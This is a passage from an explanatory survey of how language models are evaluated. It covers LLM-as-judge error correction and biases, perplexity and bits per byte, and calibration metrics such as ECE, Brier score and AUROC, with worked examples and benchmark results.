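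To test the checker, Li and colleagues planted 1,000 contradictions in 200 stories. It found 550, and 88% of the errors it reported were real. Two professional web novelists found only 171, but they earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days, so more careful readers might well have done better. The checker missed 45% of the planted errors, which suggests the true error rates are higher than those in the table.

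*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests coherence over a conversation by turning 100 film synopses into interactive stories. One model narrates while another plays a character who tries to skip ahead or deny what has happened. After every reply, an auditor model compares the narration with a ledger of established facts, such as whether a door is locked. If a second check confirms a conflict, the game ends. The best narrator, GPT-5.2, lasted 20 turns in 42% of games.

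The 42% needs careful interpretation because the player is deliberately difficult and small error rates compound when one conflict ends the game. A narrator that caused a conflict in about 4% of turns would survive all 20 turns about 42% of the time. The auditor's mistakes compound too. If it wrongly reported a conflict in 2% of turns, even a flawless narrator would survive 20 turns only 67% of the time.

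Other tests measure results instead of using a judge. In *MerchantBench*, Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) had agents run a simulated online shop for 365 days. They define long-term coherence as continuing to act with a purpose while adapting to new evidence. An agent might set a price today and learn of the resulting refunds only weeks later. The best of 16 combinations of model and agent software was Qwen3.7-Max with the Hermes framework. It ended with 27.3% of the average net assets of three human participants, none of whom had run an online shop before. Six of the 16 did worse than a simple set of fixed rules.

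Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a similar test with a vending machine business, where the score is the bank balance after a year. Earnings are easy to measure, but they depend on commercial skill as well as coherence, so Shi and colleagues also measured how regularly the agents acted. The highest-earning combination of model and software used its tools in only about 22% of its scheduled sessions during its least active 30-day period. GPT-5.6 Sol with simpler software never fell far below 100%, but it earned about a third less.

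### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Testers can treat a pass/fail judge as a classifier, just as they do with automatic answer checkers. Sensitivity (also called recall) and specificity summarise its confusion matrix. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use these numbers to correct a pass rate. If $\theta$ is the true share of good answers, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity, the judge will pass a share

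$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

The first part is good answers that the judge passes, and the second is bad answers that it lets through. Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 and passes 70% of answers, the corrected rate is 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71%. The two kinds of error happen to nearly cancel here. If the same judge passed 40%, the corrected rate would be about 29%. A rise from 40% to 70% in the judge's pass rate would therefore correspond to a true rise of about 43 points instead of 30.

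Correction also makes the result less certain, because the sensitivity and specificity are estimates. Suppose the 70% comes from 1,000 answers, and people have graded 100 good and 100 bad answers to measure the judge. A Wilson interval that ignores the judge's errors runs from about 67% to 73%. The interval Lee and colleagues recommend runs from about 64% to 80%. Grading more answers with the judge would narrow this second interval only slightly, since most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 answers people graded.

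The denominator in the correction, $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts contain no information. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies every error in the estimates. Fiedler (2026) tested judges on biology questions in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* and found that J can depend heavily on which model's answers the judge is grading. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3.

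This is a problem for teams that measure their judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the mix of good and bad answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. In Fiedler's biology test the error rates changed, and one corrected comparison ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. Measuring the judge separately on each model is safer, but it requires much of the labour the judge was meant to save.

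### Judges, people and both together

Luo and Gao also use Youden's J, under the name "net detection rate". Meta had used its judges for over a year before it first audited how well they detected conversations in which the agent itself was at fault. J was −0.022, no better than chance, even though each component had looked acceptable on its own. After several rounds of changes to the judges and guidelines, J reached 0.550. Human reviewers working with the judge reached a J of 0.611.

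Luo and Gao then compared three ways of deciding whether an agent had completed the customer's task. In the combined process, a person and the judge label each conversation separately, and a stronger reviewer settles disagreements after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning. A completed task is the positive class for precision and recall.

| Agent | Reviewer | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
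|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Judge only | 66.7% | 53.8% | 75.6% |
| A | Human only | 51.3% | 73.1% | 67.9% |
| A | Combined | 71.4% | 76.9% | 82.1% |
| B | Judge only | 55.8% | 68.6% | 75.0% |
| B | Human only | 56.1% | 51.4% | 75.0% |
| B | Combined | 67.6% | 71.4% | 81.7% |

The combined process has the best figures throughout, but Luo and Gao reported no confidence intervals or significance tests. The nine percentages for Agent A are all consistent with a sample of 78 conversations, 26 of them with a completed task. If the sample was that small, the Wilson interval for accuracy would run from about 72% to 89% for the combined process and from about 65% to 84% for the judge alone. The combined process also used an additional, more skilled reviewer, so some of its advantage may come from the extra human work.

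The human reviewers' accuracy on Agent A's conversations was 67.9%, about the same as they would have achieved by marking every conversation "not completed". Only about a third of the conversations ended with a completed task, so that rule would be right about 67% of the time.

Lu and colleagues found higher agreement in AlphaEval, where the rubrics divide each task into specific points. Two experts and a model judge, Claude Opus 4.6, each assessed 1,000 of these points.

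| Pair | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Strict expert and lenient expert | 84.7% | 0.691 |
| Strict expert and judge | 85.0% | 0.697 |
| Lenient expert and judge | 89.7% | 0.780 |

The judge agreed with each expert at least as well as the experts agreed with each other. This is probably the most we can expect of a judge on this task, since the experts disagreed on about 15% of the points. But the 1,000 points came from only 20 tasks, and points from the same task aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker than 1,000 independent points would provide.

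### Position, length and a judge's own output

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second in a comparison. Luo and Gao treat it as an established finding and cite it as a reason to check judges against human labels. A common remedy is to run each comparison twice with the order reversed and count only verdicts that stay the same. Judges that grade one answer at a time, like the one in AlphaEval, don't have this problem.

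Length bias is a tendency to give longer answers higher scores regardless of quality. It matters because people often prefer shorter answers. In *Thomson*, experts criticised every tested model for wordiness. A preference for length can also come from the metric rather than the judge. Li and colleagues rank stories by errors per 10,000 words, and also by word count divided by one plus the number of errors. The second measure always ranks the longer of two error-free stories higher.

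A model judge may also favour text that it wrote. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, checked for this in a test of whether models keep following an instruction during a conversation. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the same 200 outputs. They agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa of 0.89), and none showed a statistically significant preference for its own output.

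This is reassuring for pass-or-fail questions with a fairly clear answer, such as whether a reply has exactly three bullet points, but less so for matters of taste. Also, 200 outputs may be too few to reveal a small bias. Zhu and Yuan say that their main judge never graded its own output, yet GPT-5.4 was both the main judge and one of the seven models tested.

AlphaEval has a similar overlap, since its judge is also the model behind the highest-scoring agent. Lu and colleagues say the judge's closer agreement with the lenient expert is consistent with self-preference, but it could equally reflect general leniency. To tell the two apart, they would need to compare the judge's errors on its own model's work with its errors on other models' work. Model judges aren't always lenient, as Zhu and Yuan's was slightly stricter than their human raters.

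### Why testers use judges anyway

Models are used as graders mainly because human grading is expensive. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* covers 20 models, five levels of prompt and four styles of reasoning, which makes 400 combinations, each with many texts to grade on several qualities. The researchers considered it too expensive to have people do all the grading. A team that changes its prompt every week has the same problem on a smaller scale.

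Human grading isn't a perfect standard either. Reviewers get tired and may apply the guidelines differently. Luo and Gao report that on one product, human reviewers found only 24% of the cases in which a business had failed to supply information the agent needed. That rose to 81% after an investigation.

A model judge's errors are also relatively easy to study, because a team can run it again on the same answers after changing one line of its rubric. This is a reason to have people check a random sample of the judge's work as well as the difficult cases, as some agent teams already do. But the results go out of date, and Luo and Gao advise measuring the error rates again after any change to the product, its users, the guidelines, the judge's prompt or the model behind it.

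## Perplexity: how well a model predicts text

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts an existing text, so lower scores are better. It is one of the easiest language model tests to run because a computer can calculate it from the model's token probabilities, whereas grading coherence takes a reader.

### From probabilities to perplexity

The tester feeds the model a text that it didn't write, such as a book. At each position, the tester records the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. For a text of $N$ tokens, perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability:

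$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. In base 2, the negative log-probabilities are 1, 2, 1 and 3 bits. That makes 7 bits in total, or 1.75 bits per token, and the perplexity is $2^{1.75}$, or about 3.4. (Natural logarithms give the same perplexity.)

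A model that always spreads its probability evenly over $k$ tokens, including the right one, has a perplexity of $k$. A score of 3.4 is therefore about as good as guessing among 3.4 equally likely tokens, and a perfect predictor would score 1. A single very low probability can raise perplexity sharply. If the last token had a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.125, the perplexity would rise from 3.4 to about 11.

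Perplexity also depends on how much earlier text the model can see. *Jet-Long* (2026), a paper on handling long documents, gave models between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens from each of 100 books and scored only the next 1,024.

### Log loss, the classifier's version

People who build classifiers have long used the same calculation under the name log loss. They take the probability the classifier gave to the correct label and average its negative logarithm over all test examples. If a spam filter gave the probabilities above to the correct labels of four messages, its log loss would be 1.75 bits. Perplexity is the exponential of log loss, with the next token as the correct label.

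Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so it is an odd entry on the Software Engineering Institute's list of LLM properties. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026), which reports the survey, could reasonably have counted it under "predictive quality" on the shared list.

Log loss and accuracy can disagree, because log loss also depends on how confident the model is. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse a two-label classifier that is always equally confident. If it is right in a share $a$ of cases and always gives its chosen label a probability of $c$, its log loss is

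$$-a\ln c-(1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

A spam filter that is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident has a perplexity of 1.65. One that is right 90% of the time but always 99.9% confident has a perplexity of 2.00, about the same as giving every message a 50% chance of being spam. The more accurate filter scores worse because, when it is wrong, it gives the correct label a probability of only 0.1%. This penalty is fair if people will rely on the probabilities, but misleading if they only need the labels.

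Veličković and colleagues also found this problem in a trained model. They trained a small language model to tell whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, copies with lower log-perplexity generally had higher F1 scores (a correlation of −0.94). On 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities.

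### Different tokenisers and bits per byte

Different models often use different tokenisers, the software that splits text into tokens. This affects perplexity because the formula divides by the number of tokens. Suppose a second model's tokeniser splits the text from the first example into seven tokens instead of four, and the model gives each token a probability of 0.5. Both models give the whole text a probability of 1/128, or 7 bits. But the second model averages 1 bit per token, so its perplexity is 2 instead of 3.4.

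The usual remedy is to divide by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store it:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \text{bits per token}$$

If the text is 14 bytes long, both models score 0.5 bits per byte. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses this measure to compare models on 18,523 documents, including books, code, Reddit posts and Wikipedia articles.

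Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that bits per byte is not entirely independent of the tokeniser, though researchers often describe it that way. In untrained models, which give every token about the same probability, a larger vocabulary means more bits per token but fewer tokens per byte, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, the best score for an untrained model came at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Untrained models using two published tokenisers, each with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, differed by 0.88 bits per byte.

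This happens because tokenisers themselves learn from text. They turn common strings into single tokens, which makes ordinary text more probable from the start. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no metric can remove this advantage while also giving identical predictions the same score and giving the true probabilities the best expected score. Bits per byte is still the right measure of how compactly a model and its tokeniser together encode a text, but it is less suitable for measuring how much of that compression the model has learned.

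Bits per byte is also an unfair way to compare models across languages. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) gives the example of Khmer, whose characters typically take three bytes each, while Latin letters take one. If two models need the same number of bits for sentences with the same meaning, the one whose language uses more bytes gets a better score. In a test of small models in ten languages, the number of bytes nearly determined the ranking (a rank correlation of −0.94), and Chinese, which needs few bytes, came last. The researchers recommend comparing the total bits for translations of the same sentences, without dividing by length.

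### What developers use it for

Perplexity is used mainly in pre-training, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls it the standard metric for this stage. It suits pre-training because it measures what the model is being trained to do, and because models early in training are bad at following a test's format. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, used 16 question sets to track models during training. They measured the bits per byte of the correct answer instead of asking the models to choose an option.

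Perplexity has several other uses:

- **Compression.** Developers can shrink a model by storing its numbers less precisely, then check how much its perplexity has risen. The tokeniser stays the same, so the two scores are directly comparable.
- **Filtering training data.** A small model that has learned from clean text can score web pages, and developers can discard those with very high perplexity, which are often garbled. They may also lose good writing in an unusual style.
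- **Detecting contamination.** Suspiciously low perplexity on a test's questions can be a sign that the model saw them in training.

Perplexity is less reliable for choosing between similar models. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) made 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model, trained each further on particular tasks, and compared all 1,225 pairs. The variant with lower perplexity before the extra training did better afterwards in only 33–38% of pairs, depending on the type of task, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

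Perplexity usually improves along with other results as models get larger, but ordinary perplexity probably put some of these variants at a disadvantage because they had learned to fill gaps in a text instead of predicting the next token. When Zeng and colleagues calculated perplexity on gap-filling, the variant with the lower perplexity was the better one in 61–70% of pairs. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) gives another reason for caution, since large differences in perplexity after pre-training mostly disappeared once the models had further training on specific tasks.

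Schaeffer and Koyejo found similarly weak relationships among models that had the same layers and training documents but 85 different tokenisers. The correlation between bits per byte and test scores was −0.30 for school mathematics, −0.28 and −0.22 for two programming tests, and +0.02 for grammar. It would be close to −1 if lower bits per byte reliably meant better answers.

They explain the gap by splitting the bits needed to encode a correct multiple-choice answer into two parts. The first depends on how likely the model is to produce any of the listed options, and the second on how it divides probability among those options. Accuracy depends only on the second part, but in tests of 49 models, most of the difference in bits per byte between tokenisers came from the first.

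### A few important tokens in a long document

Perplexity may rise only slightly when a model fails at the one prediction that requires remembering the document. Suppose a 1,000-token contract names a customer at the beginning and requires the same name at the end. If a model gives the final name a probability of 0.001 and each of the other 999 tokens a probability of 0.9, its perplexity is 1.12. If it had also given the name a probability of 0.9, its perplexity would have been 1.11.

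This situation is common because most tokens are easy to predict from the text just before them. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) finds that this holds even in government reports and book chapters. Veličković and colleagues prove a more extreme version for a common family of model designs. If such a model can confidently copy arbitrarily long stretches of some sequence of bits, it will also copy some other long strings wrongly, with almost the same perplexity.

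*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) tested Llama 2 7B on arithmetic in texts longer than the model could normally handle. Adjusting how the model represents positions reduced its perplexity at 16,384 tokens from over 100 to 15.38. But its perplexity on the digits of the answers was about 16, which is worse than the 10 it would have scored by guessing evenly among the ten digits.

Bertsch and colleagues tested the problem on a larger scale. They trained 26 models with the same data and tokeniser but slightly different designs, then trained all of them further on long texts. On HELMET, a set of long-document tasks, the final scores ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Perplexity before the long-text training predicted these scores poorly. Of the 11 text samples used to measure it, WikiText gave the best predictions, explaining 39% of the variation, while academic texts and code explained between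 1% and 20%. Four of the design choices were each slightly harmful on long texts, and counting how many of them each model used explained 67% of the variation.

Some evidence also supports using perplexity. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes a comparison of several methods for extending Llama 2 7B to longer contexts. Perplexity on long government reports correlated significantly with performance on long-document tasks. Perplexity may therefore be more useful for comparing versions of one model than for comparing different designs.

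*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (2024) proposes LongPPL, which counts only the tokens that matter for understanding a long text. It finds these tokens by comparing the model's predictions when given a long stretch of earlier text with its predictions when given a short one. LongPPL had a correlation of up to −0.96 with scores on long-document tests. Bertsch and colleagues independently found that it agreed closely with two such tests.

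### Likely text, true text and useful answers

A model can predict a false statement well. If thousands of web pages repeat a myth in the same words, the myth may have a lower perplexity than an accurate correction.

Perplexity is also a poor way to grade text that a model has written. Testers have a second model score the output, but *Hacking Generative Perplexity* points out that a generator can get the best possible score by always producing the sequence to which the second model assigns the highest probability. In a set of examples in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a passage made up of repetitions had one of the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed passage that used the word "carrot" in an unusual context had the highest.

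Post-training often makes perplexity worse, even though its purpose is to make answers more useful. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, measured perplexity per word on about 80 million words from websites, books, code and other sources:

| Model family | 7B, before post-training | 7B, after post-training | 13B, before post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 9.86 | 13.91 | 8.77 |
| OLMo 2 | 9.80 | 12.76 | 8.76 |

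In both families, post-training raised perplexity by more than twice as much as increasing model size to 13 billion parameters lowered it. The post-trained models had learned to produce an assistant's replies, which differ from most web pages and books, so their higher perplexity doesn't mean they became worse assistants. Tjuatja and Neubig found that they were better at predicting some kinds of dialogue.

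*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect on predictions of human behaviour. It scored models by their log loss on people's responses in transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. Post-trained models did worse than the originals in almost every comparison. Training models to follow instructions had a small average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, but in the Qwen family the effect grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. But further training can improve these predictions if that is its aim. Centaur, a model trained on some of the experiments, did better on tasks that were new to it.

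### When the probabilities aren't available

Many product teams can't calculate perplexity for their model because the provider doesn't return token probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested 813 endpoints (access points for models) on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies. Of the 710 that gave a valid response, only 164 (23%) returned token probabilities. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Google stopped providing them for Gemini starting with version 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never provided them for Claude. OpenAI doesn't provide them for GPT-6 Astra either.

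Perplexity requires the probability of each token in a text that the tester supplies, but *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) notes that some closed services return probabilities only for tokens that the model generates itself. In practice, perplexity is mainly a test for companies that train models and people who can run an open model on their own machines.

### A metric mistaken for a goal

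When asked about their quality goals, the practitioners mentioned earlier talked about perplexity, treating a metric as an aim in itself. For *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 people who worked on text generation and surveyed another 61, mostly researchers. One interviewee said the team had to make a good text generator and had ensured that its perplexity matched the best in the field.

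It is unclear from that answer what "good" meant. In the survey, 77% of respondents listed correctness among their most important criteria and 49% listed usability, but perplexity measures neither. A team that cares about these qualities needs to test them separately, or at least show that they improve when perplexity falls.

The confusion can also affect which models people examine. Among the respondents who paid crowdworkers to judge text, 47% said they always or often did so only for models that had already scored well on automatic metrics. If perplexity is the metric, crowdworkers may never judge a model whose text readers would prefer.

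## Calibration: whether confidence matches correctness

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated spam filter is 90% confident in each of 100 labels, about 90 of them should be right. A team that can rely on a model's confidence scores can accept the confident answers automatically and have people check the rest.

Calibration is a property of a group of predictions, so a single answer can't show whether a model is calibrated. It is also separate from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

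### Measuring a classifier's confidence

A classifier's confidence is usually the softmax probability of the label it chose. Testers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0.5–0.6 and 0.6–0.7, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots these accuracies against the average confidences. A well-calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, while points below it show overconfidence and points above it show underconfidence.

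Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Suppose a spam filter labels 100 messages. On 60 of them, its average confidence is 0.9 and it gets 48 right (80%). On the other 40, its average confidence is 0.6 and it gets 26 right (65%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05. Weighting each gap by its share of the messages gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

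The ECE depends on how the tester groups messages into bins. If all 100 messages were in a single bin, the average confidence would be 0.78 and the accuracy 0.74, for an ECE of 0.04, because the filter's underconfidence on some messages would partly cancel its overconfidence on others.

The Brier score doesn't need bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

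$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A perfect score is 0, and a model that always reports 0.5 gets 0.25. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the model reports $p$, the expected score is

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term is zero only when $p=q$, so a model can't improve its expected score by exaggerating. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule, and log loss is another. The second term is the uncertainty that remains even when the model reports the right probability, so a Brier score reflects more than calibration.

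AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. If a tester picks one right answer and one wrong answer at random, AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. (People also use AUROC to measure how well a filter's scores rank spam above legitimate mail. The calculation is the same, but it compares different groups.)

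### Temperature scaling

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that modern classifiers were often overconfident and that a simple correction, temperature scaling, worked well. Temperature scaling divides the classifier's raw scores by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax, just as the temperature setting does when an LLM generates text. Developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on validation data. The correction doesn't change which label ranks highest, so it doesn't affect accuracy.

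A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence on every input. This helps if the model is overconfident everywhere, but one temperature can't fully correct a model that is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

### Why LLMs make calibration harder to test

Calibration was therefore an established property of classifiers well before LLM products existed. It is a little surprising that the Software Engineering Institute's list ties it to LLMs. Only one respondent named it, so the reason may be personal to them, but there are also some plausible general reasons.

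A classifier produces a confidence along with its label, but people testing an LLM first have to decide what "confidence" means for a written answer and how to obtain it. They may also be unable to use temperature scaling, the usual correction for poor calibration, because it needs raw scores or token probabilities that many providers don't return.

Poor calibration also has different consequences in language models than in classifiers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite research showing that people tend to act on wrong answers that sound confident and double-check right answers that sound hesitant. In an agent, another program may act on the answer before anyone reads it.

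### Where an LLM's confidence comes from

Testers use several signals of confidence, which measure different things:

| Signal | How testers obtain it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Token or sequence probability | Read it from the model's output probabilities | How likely this exact wording is |
| Agreement among answers | Ask many times and group the answers by meaning | How often the model gives this answer |
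| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a number | What the model reports about itself |
| Hedging | Look for expressions of doubt and refusals | How sure the answer sounds |

If the answer is a single token, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test, its probability works much like a classifier's confidence. For a longer answer $y$ to a question $x$, testers multiply the token probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

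Multiplying the token probabilities makes long answers look unlikely. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of five tokens gets 0.59 and one of twenty tokens gets 0.12. Taking the $n$th root, where $n$ is the number of tokens, corrects for length and gives 0.9 in both cases.

But the result still measures how likely a particular wording is, rather than how likely the answer is. If a model gives probabilities of 0.3 each to "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", it will answer Canberra 90% of the time, although none of these wordings looks likely on its own.

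Grouping answers by meaning solves this problem. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) had models answer each question 50 times at a temperature of 1. For mathematics they usually extracted the final result with simple rules, and for most other answers they used another LLM to group those with the same meaning. If 35 of the 50 answers name the same city, the model's "semantic confidence" is 70%. The tester then checks whether the most common answer is right. This method doesn't need token probabilities, but it takes many runs, and the grouping can contain mistakes.

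Asking a model to state its confidence as a number takes much less computation and works with any model that follows instructions. One benchmark's prompt specifies a whole number from 0 to 100 and defines 25 as random guessing among four options. However, the model generates the number as text, like the rest of its answer, and rewording the request can change it. It also matters whether the model gives the number before or after attempting the task, because the attempt may provide more information to base it on.

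Users see a model's confidence through hedging words such as "probably", but these words are the hardest confidence signal to score. A tester has to decide what probability each word stands for, and a reader may interpret it differently.

These signals can differ even when each is measured correctly. A model that has learned a popular myth might repeat it in 48 of 50 answers, which is 96% agreement, yet state only 60% confidence when asked. The source of an answer can also matter. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a finding that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. A calibration figure for an LLM is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester says which signal it is based on.

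### Forecasts for 100 conjectures

A test of stated confidence on research mathematics shows how much calibration and discrimination can differ. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study shapes. The model had to choose conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give its estimate for each. Instances of the same model family tried to solve them from 12 August to 1 September 2026.

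The researchers excluded eight problems that were already solved when the model made its forecasts and five whose statements turned out to be faulty. Of the remaining 87, the model solved nine, with proofs in the proof checker Lean (some of which take geometric results as assumptions). The average forecast was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions. The table groups the problems by forecast and rebuilds the ECE:

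| Forecast | Problems | Solved | Mean forecast | Share solved | Gap | Gap × share of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 2 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 | 0.2305 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 1 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 | 0.1241 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 3 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 | 0.1070 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 3 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 | 0.0414 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.0103 |

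The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.513. The model was overconfident in every bin, so the gaps all have the same sign and the ECE equals the average forecast minus the share solved.

The Brier score was 0.351. Forecasting 0.5 for every problem would have scored 0.25, and forecasting the overall success rate of 0.103 every time, which would have required knowing it in advance, would have scored 0.093.

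But the AUROC was 0.714. The nine solved and 78 unsolved problems form 702 pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem, and the solved problem had the higher forecast in about 501 of them, counting ties as half. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so raising every forecast by the same amount doesn't change it. If we subtract 0.5 from every forecast, the AUROC stays at 0.714, while the ECE falls to about 0.04 (with the same groups) and the Brier score to about 0.09. The 0.5 was chosen using these same results, so the correction would need testing on new problems.

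Ranking problems by the model's forecasts could save effort. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 0.75 (24%), compared with 5 of the other 70 (7%). However, five of the nine solved problems belong to two groups of closely related ones. Khaitan and colleagues allowed for such groups in a calculation using all 92 problems that were open at the time of the forecasts, and the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes the chance value of 0.5. There is therefore very strong evidence that the model was overconfident, but only weak evidence that it could rank the problems.

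The model often reduced a conjecture to a simpler question and treated this as nearly a proof. Its only 0.90 forecast among the 87 was for a problem it reduced to a set of inequalities but couldn't prove.

The design of the test probably also exaggerated the overconfidence. If a model's estimates contain random errors, choosing only the problems with high estimates will select many whose estimates are too high. A list chosen by someone else might have produced a smaller gap. The researchers also didn't specify how much effort went into each problem, so the forecasts may have predicted effort as well as difficulty.

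### ConfidenceBench and its random baseline

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models on more ordinary questions. Their benchmark, ConfidenceBench, has 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each. They cover spatial reasoning, precise calculation, finding particular words in well-known books, and facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times and gave its confidence with each answer.

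A guesser who is right a quarter of the time and always reports 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than this. The table compares these five with the two best models and a human volunteer. Its last column gives a different baseline, the score each would have got by always reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence.

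| Participant | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if always reporting own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
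| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Comparing a model's score with a random guesser's is a bit unfair. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its score of 0.21 is worse than the guesser's, because a 25% chance of being right leaves less uncertainty about the outcome than a 70% chance.

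The last column, which shows how each model would have done by giving the same confidence for every answer, is a more useful standard. Claude Opus 4.1 beat it and Gemini 2.5 Flash beat it slightly, so their confidence contained some information about which answers were right. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did about as well as the standard. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse, which means its confidence was misleading.

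Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the same Brier score to three decimals because Claude's lower ECE made up for its lower accuracy. The human had the lowest ECE, but this was one person with internet access and a minute per question, so the result is weak evidence about people in general.

On the questions about unknowable facts, the models usually reported 25% confidence, as they should if they were guessing, but they were right far more often than that. The human was right 28% of the time. Perhaps the models picked up clues in the answer options, as they do in other multiple-choice tests. If so, they were underconfident only because the questions weren't as unknowable as intended.

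### Hard questions and easy ones

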